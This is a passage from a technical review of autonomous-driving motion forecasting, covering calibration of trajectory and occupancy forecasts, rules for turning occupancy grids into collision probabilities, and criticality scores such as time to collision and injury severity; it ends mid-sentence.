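Few forecasting studies check calibration directly. According to *AeroCast*, most studies of models that predict several trajectories test the probabilities only indirectly, such as by measuring how close the best prediction came to the actual trajectory. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) assesses "confidence calibration" with mean average precision, the ranking score in Waymo's trajectory challenge. But that score is calculated from precision and recall, so, like AUC, it mainly tests whether the model ranks its predictions well.

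*Implicit Occupancy Flow Fields for Perception and Prediction in Self-Driving* (2023) measures calibration for occupancy forecasts. It compares three models that predict trajectories, which are drawn onto a grid for the test, with three that predict occupancy directly. All six use laser measurements of American city traffic to forecast five seconds ahead.

| Model | Predicts | AUC | Soft-IoU | Calibration error |
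|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoRela | Trajectories | 0.609 | 0.453 | 1.161 |
| LaneGCN | Trajectories | 0.620 | 0.449 | 1.138 |
| MultiPath | Trajectories | 0.625 | 0.398 | 0.916 |
| OccFlow | Occupancy | 0.675 | 0.356 | 0.348 |
| MP3 | Occupancy | 0.774 | 0.422 | 0.201 |
| ImplicitO | Occupancy | 0.799 | 0.480 | 0.193 |

Some of the calibration errors exceed 1, so they can't be plain fractions, and only the comparison between models is informative. GoRela and LaneGCN have the worst calibration and the lowest AUC, yet they beat two of the occupancy models on Soft-IoU. The study attributes this to overconfidence, which Soft-IoU rewards heavily when most vehicles are easy to predict, and 64.4% of the road users in this test didn't move at all.

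The study also tested a plain convolutional network with and without the flow-trace loss, the extra penalty that Mahjourian and colleagues use to keep motion arrows and occupancy consistent. In city traffic, the penalty improved Soft-IoU from 0.466 to 0.475 but increased the calibration error from 0.135 to 0.198, so a team checking only Soft-IoU would have missed the worse calibration.

The probabilities that a model assigns to a list of trajectories can be unreliable because of how the model is trained. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, examined "winner-take-all" training, in which a model proposes many trajectories, often 64, and learns only from the one closest to what happened. This keeps the proposals diverse, but it splits the probability of one manoeuvre among many similar trajectories. For example, a 0.7 chance of going straight might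 be split among 35 trajectories with 0.02 each, and a 0.3 chance of turning among three with 0.1 each. A planner that kept only the three most likely trajectories would then plan only for turns.

Wu and colleagues reduce the problem without retraining, either by merging similar trajectories or by sharing probability among neighbouring ones. Drawing all 64 trajectories onto a grid would also help, because each cell's value is the sum of the probabilities of the trajectories that cover it. Discarding most of the trajectories first would carry the error into the grid.

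In *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty* (2026), the models' calibration error for lane changes was below 10% before recalibration, and below 6% for the best model. Recalibration reduced it further. One common method, isotonic regression, uses separate data to fit a rising curve from predicted probabilities to observed frequencies. The curve never reverses the order of two forecasts, so it can correct the probabilities with little effect on AUC. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) reports similar improvements from recalibrating overconfident predictions of whether a camera-controlled vehicle will stay safe.

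Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, tested the predicted risk that a planned trajectory hits something, which is the number a driving system would use. Their model predicts whether each detected road user really exists and gives it several possible futures with weights, then combines these into one risk. They tested the model in two simulated towns it had not been trained on, checking 15 imaginary constant-speed trajectories at each of 5,962 recorded moments.

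With data from the car and from roadside sensors, the calibration error was small for existence (0.026) and for the weights of the futures (0.008), but larger for the risk that combines them (0.073). Trajectories with a predicted risk of 0.35 hit something only 24% of the time, and those with a predicted risk of 0.75 only 57% of the time.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that the predicted risk errs on the safe side holds in the middle of the scale but not at the bottom. Of the trajectories with a predicted risk of exactly zero, 7.1% hit a road user when the model had only the car's own detections, and 2.9% still did when roadside sensors were added. In a related comparison the share was 2.8%, and replacing the predicted futures with the real ones only lowered it to 1.8%, so most of these missed collisions probably involve road users that no sensor had detected. The figures are also less precise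 than the 89,430 test trajectories suggest, because these come from just 22 routes.

Calibration can also get worse when the input does. *OccStress* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested five 3D occupancy forecasters on input damaged by fog, lost camera frames or missing objects. Their scores fell substantially, and a model's score on clean input didn't show which kinds of damage it was sensitive to. The test measured overlap, so we don't know whether the models became less confident as they became less accurate, as a safety system would need.

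### Do better forecasts lead to safer driving?

Benchmarks usually score forecasts without connecting them to a vehicle that acts on them, according to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025). In *Closing the Loop* (2025), Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues connected trajectory forecasts to a simulated car. They paired several prediction models with two planners and had each pair drive the car through 50 difficult scenes from real recordings, such as merges and pedestrian crossings. One planner considers only the most likely future of each road user. The other prepares separate plans for several futures and delays choosing between them.

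In the table, the forecast error is the average distance between the real path and the best of six guesses. The driving score runs from 0 to 1 and combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Forecast | Error, in metres | Score, single-future planner | Score, multi-future planner | Collisions, multi-future planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 | 2% |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 | 6% |
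| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 | 8% |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 | 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 | 2% |
| Simple extrapolation | 2.23 or more | 0.697 | 0.748 | 4% |

MTR-Mini, a version of MTR with 86% fewer parameters, ranked fifth for accuracy but led to the best driving of all the learned models. With the single-future planner, simple extrapolation did as well as MTR and better than Wayformer. The choice of planner made a bigger difference than the choice of forecasting model. Even with perfect forecasts of what others would do, the single-future planner collided in 12% of scenes, compared with 2% for the other planner.

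The differences between the learned models are too small to rank them. One collision in 50 scenes is 2%, and a collision that is the car's fault sets that scene's score to zero. This can lower the average by up to 0.02, which is more than MTR-Mini's lead of 0.013 over Wayformer. The experiment shows that a much worse forecast hurts a planner that can use several futures, but it provides no evidence that a gain of ten centimetres in accuracy makes driving safer.

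Bouzidi and colleagues also found that Autobot's forecasts changed more from one moment to the next than those of MTR or Wayformer, and that the single-future planner drove worst with Autobot's forecasts. When the forecast of another car's movements keeps changing, a planner brakes and steers jerkily. Ordinary tests miss this problem because they score each forecast separately, whether it consists of trajectories or grids.

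Comparisons of complete driving systems are less direct. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight planners' scores on recordings with their scores in a simulation that responded to their actions. The overall scores agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. The collision part of the recorded score had a correlation of only 0.45 with simulated driving, which could easily be chance with eight planners. *OccWAM* (2026) presents a model that outperforms the models it was compared with in both occupancy forecasting and planning. Better forecasts may have improved its planning, but the models differ in too many other ways to show that this is the reason.

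In *CoSel*, Li and colleagues checked what their system had predicted before each crash. Over 85 simulated routes, it had 31 collisions with other road users. In 27 of them, the predicted risk of the planner's preferred trajectory had exceeded the system's limit at some point in the last three seconds, so the system had detected a danger and reacted, but the car still crashed. In 19 of the 31, the car was standing still or was hit from behind. Better probabilities might have prevented some of these crashes by giving an earlier warning.

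## How do you get the probability of a collision from a grid?

To check whether a planned path is dangerous, a system can lay the ego vehicle's footprint over the predicted grid and read the cells underneath. *LAVQA* (2025), a framework for sharing control between a person and a self-driving car, defines the collision probability at one moment as the chance that the ego vehicle's region and an obstacle's region overlap. On a grid, this is the chance that at least one cell under the footprint is occupied, which the cell values don't determine even if they are all correct.

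The same grid can correspond to different collision probabilities. Suppose the footprint covers eight cells, each with a probability of 0.1. If the values all come from one motion hypothesis, in which a car covers all eight cells at once, the collision probability is 0.1. But the values could also come from eight hypotheses about a cyclist, each with probability 0.1 and each placing the cyclist in a different cell. Only one of these hypotheses can be true, so their probabilities add up to a collision probability of 0.8.

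There are three simple rules for combining the cells:

| Rule | Result | Exact when |
|---|---|---|
| Take the largest value | 0.1 | the cell with the largest value is occupied whenever any of the others is |
| Multiply the chances that each cell is free, and subtract from 1 | 0.57 | the cells are independent |
| Add the values, up to a limit of 1 | 0.8 | no two of the cells can be occupied together |

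The maximum is a lower bound, because a collision is at least as likely as the occupation of any single cell. The sum is an upper bound (Boole's inequality), because it counts a future once for every cell the road user covers in it. The product rule always gives a result between these two, but it can be too high or too low. The grid shows only that the collision probability is between 0.1 and 0.8.

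The range is wider for a real car. A footprint of 4.5 by 2 metres covers 36 half-metre cells. If one hypothesis with probability 0.1 covers them all, the product rule gives 0.98 and the sum is capped at 1, so a system using either rule would brake hard for a 10% chance of collision. The maximum gives the correct 0.1 here, but it is too low when different hypotheses cover different parts of the ego vehicle. If another car hits the front bumper under one hypothesis and the rear bumper under another, each with probability 0.1, the collision probability is 0.2 but the maximum is still 0.1.

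### Smaller cells, higher risk

Another fault of the product rule is that the collision probability it gives rises as the cells get smaller, even if the ground stays the same. Laconte, Debain and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Lambda-Field* with a robot crossing a patch of ground where every cell has an occupancy probability of 0.1. On a coarse grid the robot crosses two cells, and the rule gives a collision probability of 0.19. On a grid with cells half as long it crosses four, and the rule gives 0.34. Halving the cells twice more would raise the result to 0.57 and then 0.81.

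Laconte, Kasmi and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Occupancy Mapping Framework for Risk-Aware Path Planning in Unstructured Environments*, trace this to the correlation between neighbouring places, which they consider impossible to estimate accurately. The example assumes that both grids hold the same value. If two small cells at 0.1 were independent, the large cell covering them would have a probability of 0.19, and the two grids would agree. Both grids can hold 0.1 only if the two halves of each large cell are always occupied together, and then the product rule is wrong for the fine grid. The maximum is 0.1 on both grids, while the sum doubles from 0.2 on the coarse grid to 0.4 on the fine one.

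### A rate per square metre

Laconte and colleagues' remedy is to store a different quantity. Each cell of a Lambda-Field holds a rate λ, the expected number of collisions per square metre. To get from rates to a probability, cut the area that the robot sweeps over into small pieces of area Δa. The chance of a collision in one piece is λΔa, so the chance of crossing all of them safely is

(1 − λ₁Δa) · (1 − λ₂Δa) · … · (1 − λ_NΔa).

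For a very small piece, 1 − λΔa is almost the same as exp(−λΔa), and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents. As the pieces shrink, the sum becomes an integral, and the collision probability is

P = 1 − exp(−∫ λ da).

On a grid, the integral is the area of a cell times the sum of the rates in the cells the robot crosses. In one of Laconte and colleagues' examples, a robot crosses 58 cells with a rate of 0.1 and one with a rate of 2, each 0.04 m² in area. The integral is 0.04 × 7.8 = 0.312, so the collision probability is 1 − e^(−0.312) ≈ 0.27. Cutting every cell into quarters would not change the result, because there would be four times as many cells, each with a quarter of the area.

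The rates come from counting laser beams. If *h* beams hit something in a cell, *m* beams pass through it, and the sensor can locate a hit only to within an area *e*, then

λ = (1/e) · ln(1 + h/m).

This also helps with obstacles that let some beams through, such as tall grass or a wire fence. An ordinary occupancy grid that gives hits and misses equal weight will eventually treat a cell that stops 49% of beams as free. In the Lambda-Field, the cell's probability stays at 49% if *e* equals the cell's area. In *SAFARI*, Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) used an extended version on a four-legged robot that searched for hazardous objects. The robot covered an average of 98.7% of the accessible area in 11 outdoor missions, which is good evidence that the map is practical, but not that its collision probabilities are accurate.

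Those maps assume that obstacles stand still. Laconte, Randriamiarintsoa and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Lambda-Field*, extend the method to traffic by using the expected rate in each cell at the time the robot will cross it:

P = 1 − exp(−Σ Δa · E[λ(cell i at time tᵢ)]).

Particles represent the possible obstacles. Each has a speed, a class and a size. A pedestrian is a circle 40 centimetres across, and a vehicle is a rectangle of 2 by 1 metres, which is much smaller than a real car. To get the expected rate in a cell, Laconte and colleagues multiply each particle's rate by the chance that it is the obstacle in that cell and by the chance that it still exists, then add up the results. A particle's chance of existing falls if it passes through a wall or if no laser beam has hit it for a while.

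### What the Poisson assumption costs

The formula treats collisions as a Poisson process, in which events in one patch of ground are independent of events in the next. This assumption suits rocks scattered in long grass. But for eight cells that each have a probability of 0.1, the formula gives 0.57, the same as the product rule. The answer is consistent between grids, but it is still not right for a solid object.

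Suppose there is a 10% chance that a car with a footprint of 9 m² will be standing across the road. For a path that runs over the car's whole footprint to get a risk of 10%, λ has to be 0.0117 per square metre. A path that clips just one square metre of the footprint then gets a risk of 1.2%, although it hits the car in the same 10% of futures. Raising λ until the second path gets 10% gives the first path 61%, so no single rate is right for both. Giving the particles a size doesn't solve this, because the formula still adds up the rate over every cell that the robot crosses.

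In their version for stationary obstacles, Laconte and colleagues count only the strip swept by the robot's front, because its body follows over ground the front has already crossed safely. This is not enough on roads, where another car can drive into that ground and hit the ego vehicle from the side.

### Is the largest danger enough?

Researchers also disagree about whether to use the maximum. *Probabilistic Grid-based Collision Risk Prediction for Driving Application*, a 2014 paper by Rummelhard, Nègre, Perrollaz and Laugier, estimates a time to collision for each cell instead of for each detected object. Rummelhard, Lussereau and colleagues describe the procedure in *Perception and Automation for Intelligent Mobility in Dynamic Environments*. A computer moves the contents of every cell and the ego vehicle forward in short steps until they meet, then records the time on the cell that the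 colliding part came from. It adds up the results over periods such as one, two and three seconds to get a risk for each cell.

These risks have to be combined into one number. According to Laconte and colleagues, Rummelhard's group defined the risk as the probability of colliding with a specific area, but argued that taking the largest value over the cells tends to work better. This is plausible, because one approaching car gives dozens of cells nearly the same risk, and the product rule would count each cell as a separate danger.

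Laconte and colleagues object that the maximum ignores every danger except the largest. They compare a path that has a 90% chance of hitting one pedestrian and a 91% chance of hitting another with a path that has a 95% chance of hitting a single pedestrian. The first path has the lower maximum, so it is rated safer. If its two pedestrians move independently, the chance of hitting at least one of them is 99.1%. If they walk side by side, that chance may be as low as 91%, and the first path then does have the lower collision probability. But whether or not they move independently, the first path hits 1.81 pedestrians on average, compared with 0.95 on the second.

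The maximum is therefore better for the many cells of one solid object, and the product or the sum for separate objects. A system that uses both needs a record of which cells belong to which road user, and an ordinary grid doesn't have one. The identity labels that Mahjourian and colleagues pass along their motion arrows could provide it, but after three seconds they are wrong or missing for a quarter of the occupied cells. To test their system, Rummelhard and colleagues used its risk estimates to brake a Renault Zoe on a closed street as a dummy crossed in front of it. It worked in a real car, but the test didn't compare the maximum with any other rule.

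### The same problem over time

A braking system needs the probability of a collision within the next few seconds, not just at one moment. The three rules can also combine the probabilities from different moments, but they produce the same kinds of error.

On the road with five cells, the two drivers produce identical grids. The probability that cell 3 is occupied is 0 at the first moment, 0.7 at the second and 0.3 at the third. If the ego vehicle is standing in cell 3, the steady driver is certain to hit it, at either the second or the third moment. The less steady driver either reaches the cell at the second moment, with probability 0.7, or passes over it between the second and third, so the collision probability is 0.7 if only the forecast moments count. The sum gives 1, which is correct for the steady driver, and the maximum gives 0.7, which is correct for the less steady one. The product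 rule gives 0.79, which is wrong for both.

Checking more often makes the product rule less accurate, just as smaller cells do. If a broken-down car has a 10% chance of blocking the ego vehicle's position for three seconds, the rule gives a collision probability of 27% with one check per second and 96% with ten. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) still assumes that collisions at different time steps are independent.

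In *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017) avoid the double counting by looking at when the other vehicle enters the ego vehicle's outline, since an overlap can last for many time steps but begins only once. They call taking the maximum over time a heuristic. They also point out that a high overlap probability often comes too late, because it includes futures in which the crash has already happened.

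Their method calculates a rate of entry per second. For the ego vehicle's front edge, at *x* = *x*₀, it is

rate(t) = −∫∫ v · p(x₀, y, v; t) dv dy,

where *p* is the probability density for the other vehicle's position and its speed *v* towards or away from that edge. The integral covers the width of the edge and only negative values of *v*, which mean that the vehicle is approaching. Adding the rates for all four edges and integrating over time gives the expected number of entries. This is an upper bound on the collision probability, because a vehicle that enters twice counts twice. In simulation that hardly ever happened. Of ten million simulated movements over eight seconds, 45.02% entered the outline at least once, while the expected number of entries was 0.4511.

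This calculation needs positions and speeds together, which a plain occupancy grid doesn't hold. Occupancy flow can provide a rough version. On the five-cell road, the steady driver's arrows show new arrivals in cell 3 with probabilities of 0.7 and then 0.3, which add up to 1. The other driver's arrows show an arrival with probability 0.7 and then a car that was already there, so the total stays at 0.7. Both totals are correct. If the ego vehicle were moving, the system would also have to account for its motion.

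A network can also learn the links over time directly. *CorrRisk-WM* (2026), a model for planning in dangerous situations, predicts for each step *k* the chance *h* that a collision or near-miss happens at that step, given that it hasn't happened before. The probability over the whole horizon is then

P = 1 − (1 − h₀)(1 − h₁) … (1 − h_{K−1}).

This formula looks like the product rule, but it is exact because each *h* already depends on the earlier steps. For the steady driver, *h* is 0.7 at the second moment and 1 at the third, since a car that hasn't yet reached cell 3 is certain to do so then. For the other driver, *h* is 0.7 and then 0. This gives the correct collision probabilities, 1 and 0.7. The network has to learn these conditional chances from recordings of whole futures because they can't be worked out from a finished grid.

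### Risks measured in seconds

Formulas that integrate over time can also have inconsistent units. Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, estimate the risk of overtaking in a car race. They acknowledge that the exact answer needs the joint distribution over time, and they use a Poisson process as an approximation. They calculate a rate, λ(t) = *P*(t) / (1 − *P*(t)), from the overlap probability *P*(t) at each instant, and the total risk is 1 − exp(−∫ λ dt).

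This rate is a ratio of two probabilities, so it has no unit. Integrating it over time gives a time, so the total risk depends on the unit used. An overlap probability of 0.1 that lasts for one second gives a total risk of 10.5% with time in seconds, but almost 100% with time in milliseconds. Using seconds amounts to assuming about one independent chance of a collision per second. That worked well in their test on 446 simulated overtaking manoeuvres, where the method's average error was 77% lower than that of five other methods. It may not work for dangers that last much longer or shorter. For the broken-down car, it would give 28% instead of 10%.

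Steppich and Gerdts (2026), in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, run into a similar difficulty. They start from a probability density for each obstacle's position and draw a disk around the ego vehicle to allow for the size of both. They then consider three ways of combining several obstacles:

- Multiply the chances of avoiding each obstacle.
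- Calculate the average number of collisions in the worst few per cent of cases, a measure known as conditional value-at-risk.
- Add the densities and treat the total as the rate of a Poisson process.

They add the densities because conditional value-at-risk usually takes too much computing for real-time use, and the product can become very small on long or dangerous paths. Adding densities causes no trouble at a single moment. The integral over the disk is then the expected number of obstacles inside it, which can correctly exceed 1. For one obstacle, the integral is exactly the probability that the obstacle is in the disk.

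Steppich and Gerdts then integrate over time as well and call the result the expected number of collisions. But integrating a density per square metre over an area and then over time gives a quantity in seconds, which is the average total time that obstacles spend inside the disk. Their check shows this, because the integral over the whole plane equals the number of obstacles times the length of the forecast, so two obstacles over five seconds give 10. Altendorfer and Wilkmann had already warned in 2017 that such an integral is not a probability.

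The same integral appears in their product formula, where it can cause larger errors. If two obstacles are each certain to be in the disk for three seconds, each factor is 1 − 3 = −2, and the "probability" of staying safe is 4. For conditional value-at-risk, they divide the integral by the length of the forecast. This removes the unit, but the result is a share of time, not a chance of collision. An obstacle that is certain to sweep through the disk for half a second of a five-second forecast gets a value of 0.1.

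Minimising the time spent near obstacles can still be sensible, but it makes fast driving look safer. Laconte and colleagues describe the same effect in an earlier risk measure by Heiden and others. Under that measure, crossing 10 metres of ground with an occupancy probability of 0.1 has a risk of 19% at 5 m/s but only 10% at 10 m/s. The benefit of speed is partly real in moving traffic, because a car that clears a junction sooner gives others less time to reach it, but there is no such benefit when the obstacle is stationary.

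Steppich and Gerdts mainly want a risk map that an optimisation program can use efficiently. Such programs follow the slope of the risk towards safer paths, but a grid has flat areas with sudden steps between them. Steppich and Gerdts replace each density with a B-spline surface, which consists of polynomial pieces that join smoothly. They can adjust the surface to match the original density more closely or to be smoother. To compare settings, they had the program plan a 60-metre drive past two moving obstacles many times from slightly different starting points.

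| Risk map | Average iterations | Change in average running time |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the original density | 74.8 | – |
| Balanced | 53.8 | −33% |
| Smoothest | 45.1 | −50% |

In their conclusion, they attribute the reduction of up to 50% to the balanced map, but their results show that the smoothest map produced it. The program also scored each path on the same smoothed map it had used for planning, so the scores don't show whether the faster calculation led to a more dangerous path.

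### Keeping the links

The simplest way to avoid these errors is to check for collisions before adding up the probabilities. For each hypothesis *s* of a road user, let *c* be 1 if the two footprints overlap at any moment within the horizon and 0 if they never do. The collision probability with that road user is then

P = Σ_s c_s · p_s.

Each hypothesis counts once, however many cells and moments it involves. The formula gives 0.1 and 0.8 for the two versions of the eight-cell example, and 1 and 0.7 for the two drivers. The Ingolstadt method has the information this calculation needs until it adds the hypotheses together in the grid. Li and colleagues use the same kind of check in *CoSel*. Their planned trajectories cover two seconds, and to catch later conflicts they extend the check by assuming the ego vehicle continues straight at its last speed.

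Counting correctly doesn't fix errors in the forecast. In *CoSel*, even the best predicted future was off by an average of 0.5 metres over the first two seconds and by 2 metres at four seconds. This is probably one reason its predicted risks were too high in the middle of the scale.

Storing a separate grid for every hypothesis would keep the same information, but it takes a lot of memory. With 1,200 hypotheses and three grids of 6,400 cells for each, one road user needs about 23 million values. Storing one set of grids per road user takes much less memory and separates the two pedestrians in Laconte and colleagues' example. But it still mixes each road user's hypotheses, so it can't distinguish the two drivers on the five-cell road. The risks from different road users also have to be combined, and the total again depends on whether the road users move independently.

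Joint samples from a generative model also capture how road users' movements depend on each other. The system estimates the collision probability as the share of sampled futures in which anything hits the ego vehicle. Small probabilities take many samples to estimate. If the true probability is 1%, 100 independent samples will contain no collision 37% of the time, and estimating the probability with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 9,900 samples.

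Another option is to enlarge the obstacle by the shape of the ego vehicle and treat the ego vehicle as a point. For two cars of 4.5 by 2 metres pointing the same way, the enlarged obstacle measures 9 by 4 metres, and the cars overlap exactly when the ego vehicle's centre lies inside it. If the forecast is drawn with enlarged obstacles, the cell at the ego vehicle's centre gives the probability of a collision with one road user at that moment, apart from rounding to the grid. Probabilities then have to be combined only across moments, not across cells.

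The enlarged shape depends on the angle between the two vehicles, so the system needs a different grid for each direction the ego vehicle might point. A disk avoids this because it is the same from every side, but it fits a car poorly. Steppich and Gerdts suggest a radius equal to the sum of the two vehicles' half-lengths and a safety margin. For these two cars, the radius would be at least 4.5 metres, so a car passing normally in the next lane, with its centre 3.5 metres away, would count as a collision.

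## How is the criticality of a scene scored?

A criticality score expresses how dangerous a traffic scene is as one number. A braking system can compare it with a threshold, and test engineers can use it to search hours of recordings for dangerous moments. Collision probability is one such score, but most scores in use are simpler. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2021) reviews 43 of them, some developed in the 1970s to study human drivers. The best-known scores assume a single future for each road user.

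### Time to collision, post-encroachment time and required braking

The most widely used score, according to *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026), is time to collision, or TTC, which Hayward introduced in 1972. It is the time until two vehicles touch if both move as predicted, usually at constant speed. For one car following another at a distance *d*,

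TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂),

where *v₁* is the follower's speed and *v₂* the leader's. A car doing 20 m/s that is 25 metres behind one doing 15 m/s has a TTC of 5 seconds. If the predicted movements never meet, the TTC is infinite.

A scene can be dangerous even when its TTC is infinite. Two cars driving 5 metres apart at 30 m/s have an infinite TTC because the gap between them isn't shrinking. If the leader brakes at 9 m/s² and the follower doesn't react, they collide after 1.05 seconds.

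Westhofen and colleagues point out that TTC is also infinite in many scenes at junctions, because it is finite only if the prediction puts both vehicles in the same place at the same time. Suppose two cars, each 4.5 by 2 metres, approach a crossing at right angles at 10 m/s, with their centres 20 and 28 metres from the point where their paths cross. At constant speed they just miss each other, so the TTC is infinite. But if the car further away accelerates at only 0.6 m/s², they collide after 2.3 seconds.

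Post-encroachment time, or PET, handles this scene better. It is the gap between one vehicle leaving the area where the paths cross and the other entering it:

PET = t_entry(second vehicle) − t_exit(first vehicle).

If both cars keep their speed, the PET is 0.15 seconds, which correctly marks a near miss. But the PET is only known afterwards, so it can't be used to trigger the brakes. It is also misleading when someone prevents a crash at the last moment. If the second driver brakes as hard as possible, stops just short of the crossing and waits there for five seconds, the PET is more than five seconds and the scene looks harmless. A predictive version of PET estimates both times in advance, but it again relies on one predicted movement per vehicle.

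A third approach is to calculate how hard the follower has to brake. If the leader's acceleration is *a₂*, the follower needs an acceleration of

a_req = a₂ − (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d),

where a negative value means braking. Westhofen and colleagues print a plus sign before the fraction, which must be a mistake. With a leader at steady speed, their version would never call for any braking. Dividing the required braking by the hardest braking available gives the brake threat number. At 1 or above, braking alone can't prevent the collision.

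This score can change abruptly when a car cuts in. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s, and a car in the next lane is 20 metres ahead at 20 m/s. While the system predicts that the other car will stay in its lane, the required braking is zero. Once the system predicts a lane change, the required braking rises to 2.5 m/s². If the system recognises the lane change a second later, the gap has halved and the required braking is 5 m/s². A forecast that gave the lane change a probability of 0.3 from the start would have shown some danger earlier.

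Methods often combine several scores. *EPSM* (2025), which rates perception errors, uses three because single scores do not work well across different scenes. Combining scores helps only if they measure different things. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared several on nuScenes recordings. With one of its two collision checks, every pair of established scores had an absolute correlation above 0.69. A new score for the effort of swerving had correlations below 0.15 with time to collision (TTC) and required braking. The swerving score therefore adds information that a second braking score would not, though a low correlation doesn't prove that it measures danger well.

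Another remedy is the "worst time to collision", which considers every movement two vehicles could physically make and takes the earliest collision. It no longer depends on a single future, but it ignores how likely each one is. Two cars passing on a country road with 1.5 metres between them could collide within half a second if both swerved towards each other at 7 m/s², so this measure rates almost every oncoming car as critical.

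### The grid score of 2016

Predicted grids include many futures and also weight them by probability. Nadarajan and Botsch proposed a score based on them in 2016. It needs a second set of grids, which give the probability that the ego vehicle itself will be in each cell. For every cell and forecast moment, the system multiplies the two probabilities, then takes the largest product:

c = max over t, i, j of P_others(t, i, j) · P_ego(t, i, j).

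Nadarajan and Botsch did not test the score.

Taking the maximum can greatly understate the danger. Suppose the ego vehicle's path is certain, so its cells hold a 1. Another car has ten possible movements, each with probability 0.09, and each hits a different cell of that path. The car can make only one of them, so their probabilities add up to a collision probability of 0.9, but the score is 0.09. If a car in a second scene has a single dangerous movement with probability 0.2, that scene scores 0.2. The system would rate the second scene more than twice as critical, although a collision is 4.5 times as likely in the first.

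The error is usually smaller for real cars, because they cover many cells. If the ten possible positions are a metre apart in a row and the car is 4.5 metres long, it would cover the same cell from up to five of them. The score is then 0.45, half the true probability.

Uncertainty about the ego vehicle lowers the score too. Suppose another vehicle is certain to block ten cells, and the ego vehicle will enter exactly one of them, with probability 0.1 for each. A collision is certain, but the product for each cell is only 0.1. A driver who might brake, swerve or do nothing can therefore be rated safer than one whose path is known, even if all three choices end in a crash.

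Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the ego vehicle and the others move independently. Suppose two drivers approach a narrow gap from opposite ends, and each has a probability of 0.5 of entering it. Multiplying gives a probability of 0.25 that both enter, but the true probability is 0 if one always waits for the other and 0.5 if they always make the same choice.

If the movements are independent and the grids are correct, the score can't be higher than the collision probability, except where two vehicles occupy the same cell without touching. Apart from that case, taking the maximum can only make a scene look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error for a braking system.

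Scores based on whole trajectories avoid this error. Westhofen and colleagues describe one by Sánchez Morales and others that multiplies the probabilities of each ego trajectory and each trajectory of another road user, then adds up the products for the pairs that collide. In the example with ten movements, this gives the correct 0.9. But the sum covers all road users, so it can exceed 1, like the uncapped sum for a cell in a predicted grid.

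Schreier, Willert and Adamy developed a manoeuvre-based score in *Bayesian, Maneuver-Based, Long-Term Trajectory Prediction and Criticality Assessment for Driver Assistance Systems* (2014). Their method estimates which manoeuvre each driver is performing and allows for differences in how drivers perform it. It then simulates many random futures to estimate the collision probability. The score is the time until that probability exceeds a chosen limit. Like TTC, it is measured in seconds, but it takes many futures into account.

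Suppose the ten movements reach the ego vehicle's path one after another, between 1.0 and 1.9 seconds from now. The cumulative collision probability then rises by 0.09 every tenth of a second and passes 0.5 at 1.5 seconds, so a limit of 0.5 gives a score of 1.5 seconds. The score depends heavily on the chosen limit. With a limit of 0.95 it would be infinite, because the probability reaches only 0.9.

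### A likely collision or no way out?

Researchers use "criticality" both for how likely a collision is on the expected path and for how bad the best remaining escape is. The two can differ widely, as in these two scenes, where the ego vehicle is travelling at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h). In the first, a stationary car is 40 metres ahead. In the second, a pedestrian stands at the kerb 8 metres ahead, with a 5% chance of stepping out, and an oncoming truck blocks the other lane.

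| Scene | Collision probability if the ego vehicle carries on | Braking needed to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car | 100% | 2.5 m/s² |
| Pedestrian at the kerb | 5% | 12.3 m/s², if the pedestrian steps out |

A collision with the stationary car is certain unless the ego vehicle brakes, but gentle braking is enough. Full braking at 9 m/s² would stop the ego vehicle in 10.9 metres, so it could wait another 2.1 seconds before braking. A collision with the pedestrian is unlikely, but if the pedestrian steps out, no ordinary car can stop in time, so the only good response is to slow down beforehand.

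Westhofen and colleagues describe several scores based on how a vehicle can still avoid a collision. "Time to react" is the latest moment at which braking, steering or accelerating could still prevent it. The trajectory criticality index measures how difficult the least demanding manoeuvre would be. An optimisation program finds that manoeuvre, taking into account the tyre grip it needs and the distance it keeps from obstacles.

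These scores usually treat the movements of other road users as known, so they have the same weakness as TTC. Predicted grids could supply several possible futures instead. In 2017, Nadarajan and colleagues proposed a rule for ranking the ego vehicle's possible trajectories. The rule also gives a danger value for the best trajectory, which can be used to score how safe an escape remains.

### How bad would the collision be?

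A collision probability doesn't distinguish between a scratched bumper and a death. In the 2016 score, the grids hold a 1 along the road limits, so a path that is certain to touch the kerb gets the same score as one that is certain to end in a head-on crash.

A common measure of severity is Δv, the change in a vehicle's speed during the impact. If a vehicle of mass *m₁* runs into one of mass *m₂* travelling in the same direction, the size of the change is

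Δv = (v₁ − v₂) · m₂ / (m₁ + m₂).

Westhofen and colleagues cite a model by Joksch in which the probability of a fatality is about (Δv / 31.74)⁴, with Δv in m/s. If a 1.5-tonne car hits a stationary car of the same mass at 14 m/s, its Δv is 7 m/s and the probability is 0.24%. If it hits a stationary 30-tonne truck instead, the probability is 3.1%, about 13 times as high. Doubling the speed multiplies either probability by 16.

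Serafim Guardini, Spalanzani and colleagues (2020), in *Employing Severity of Injury to Contextualize Complex Risk Mitigation Scenarios*, put severity into an occupancy grid. They estimate the impact speed for each cell and look up the probabilities of slight, severe and fatal injury for the type of road user there, using curves from accident data. The risk in the cell is

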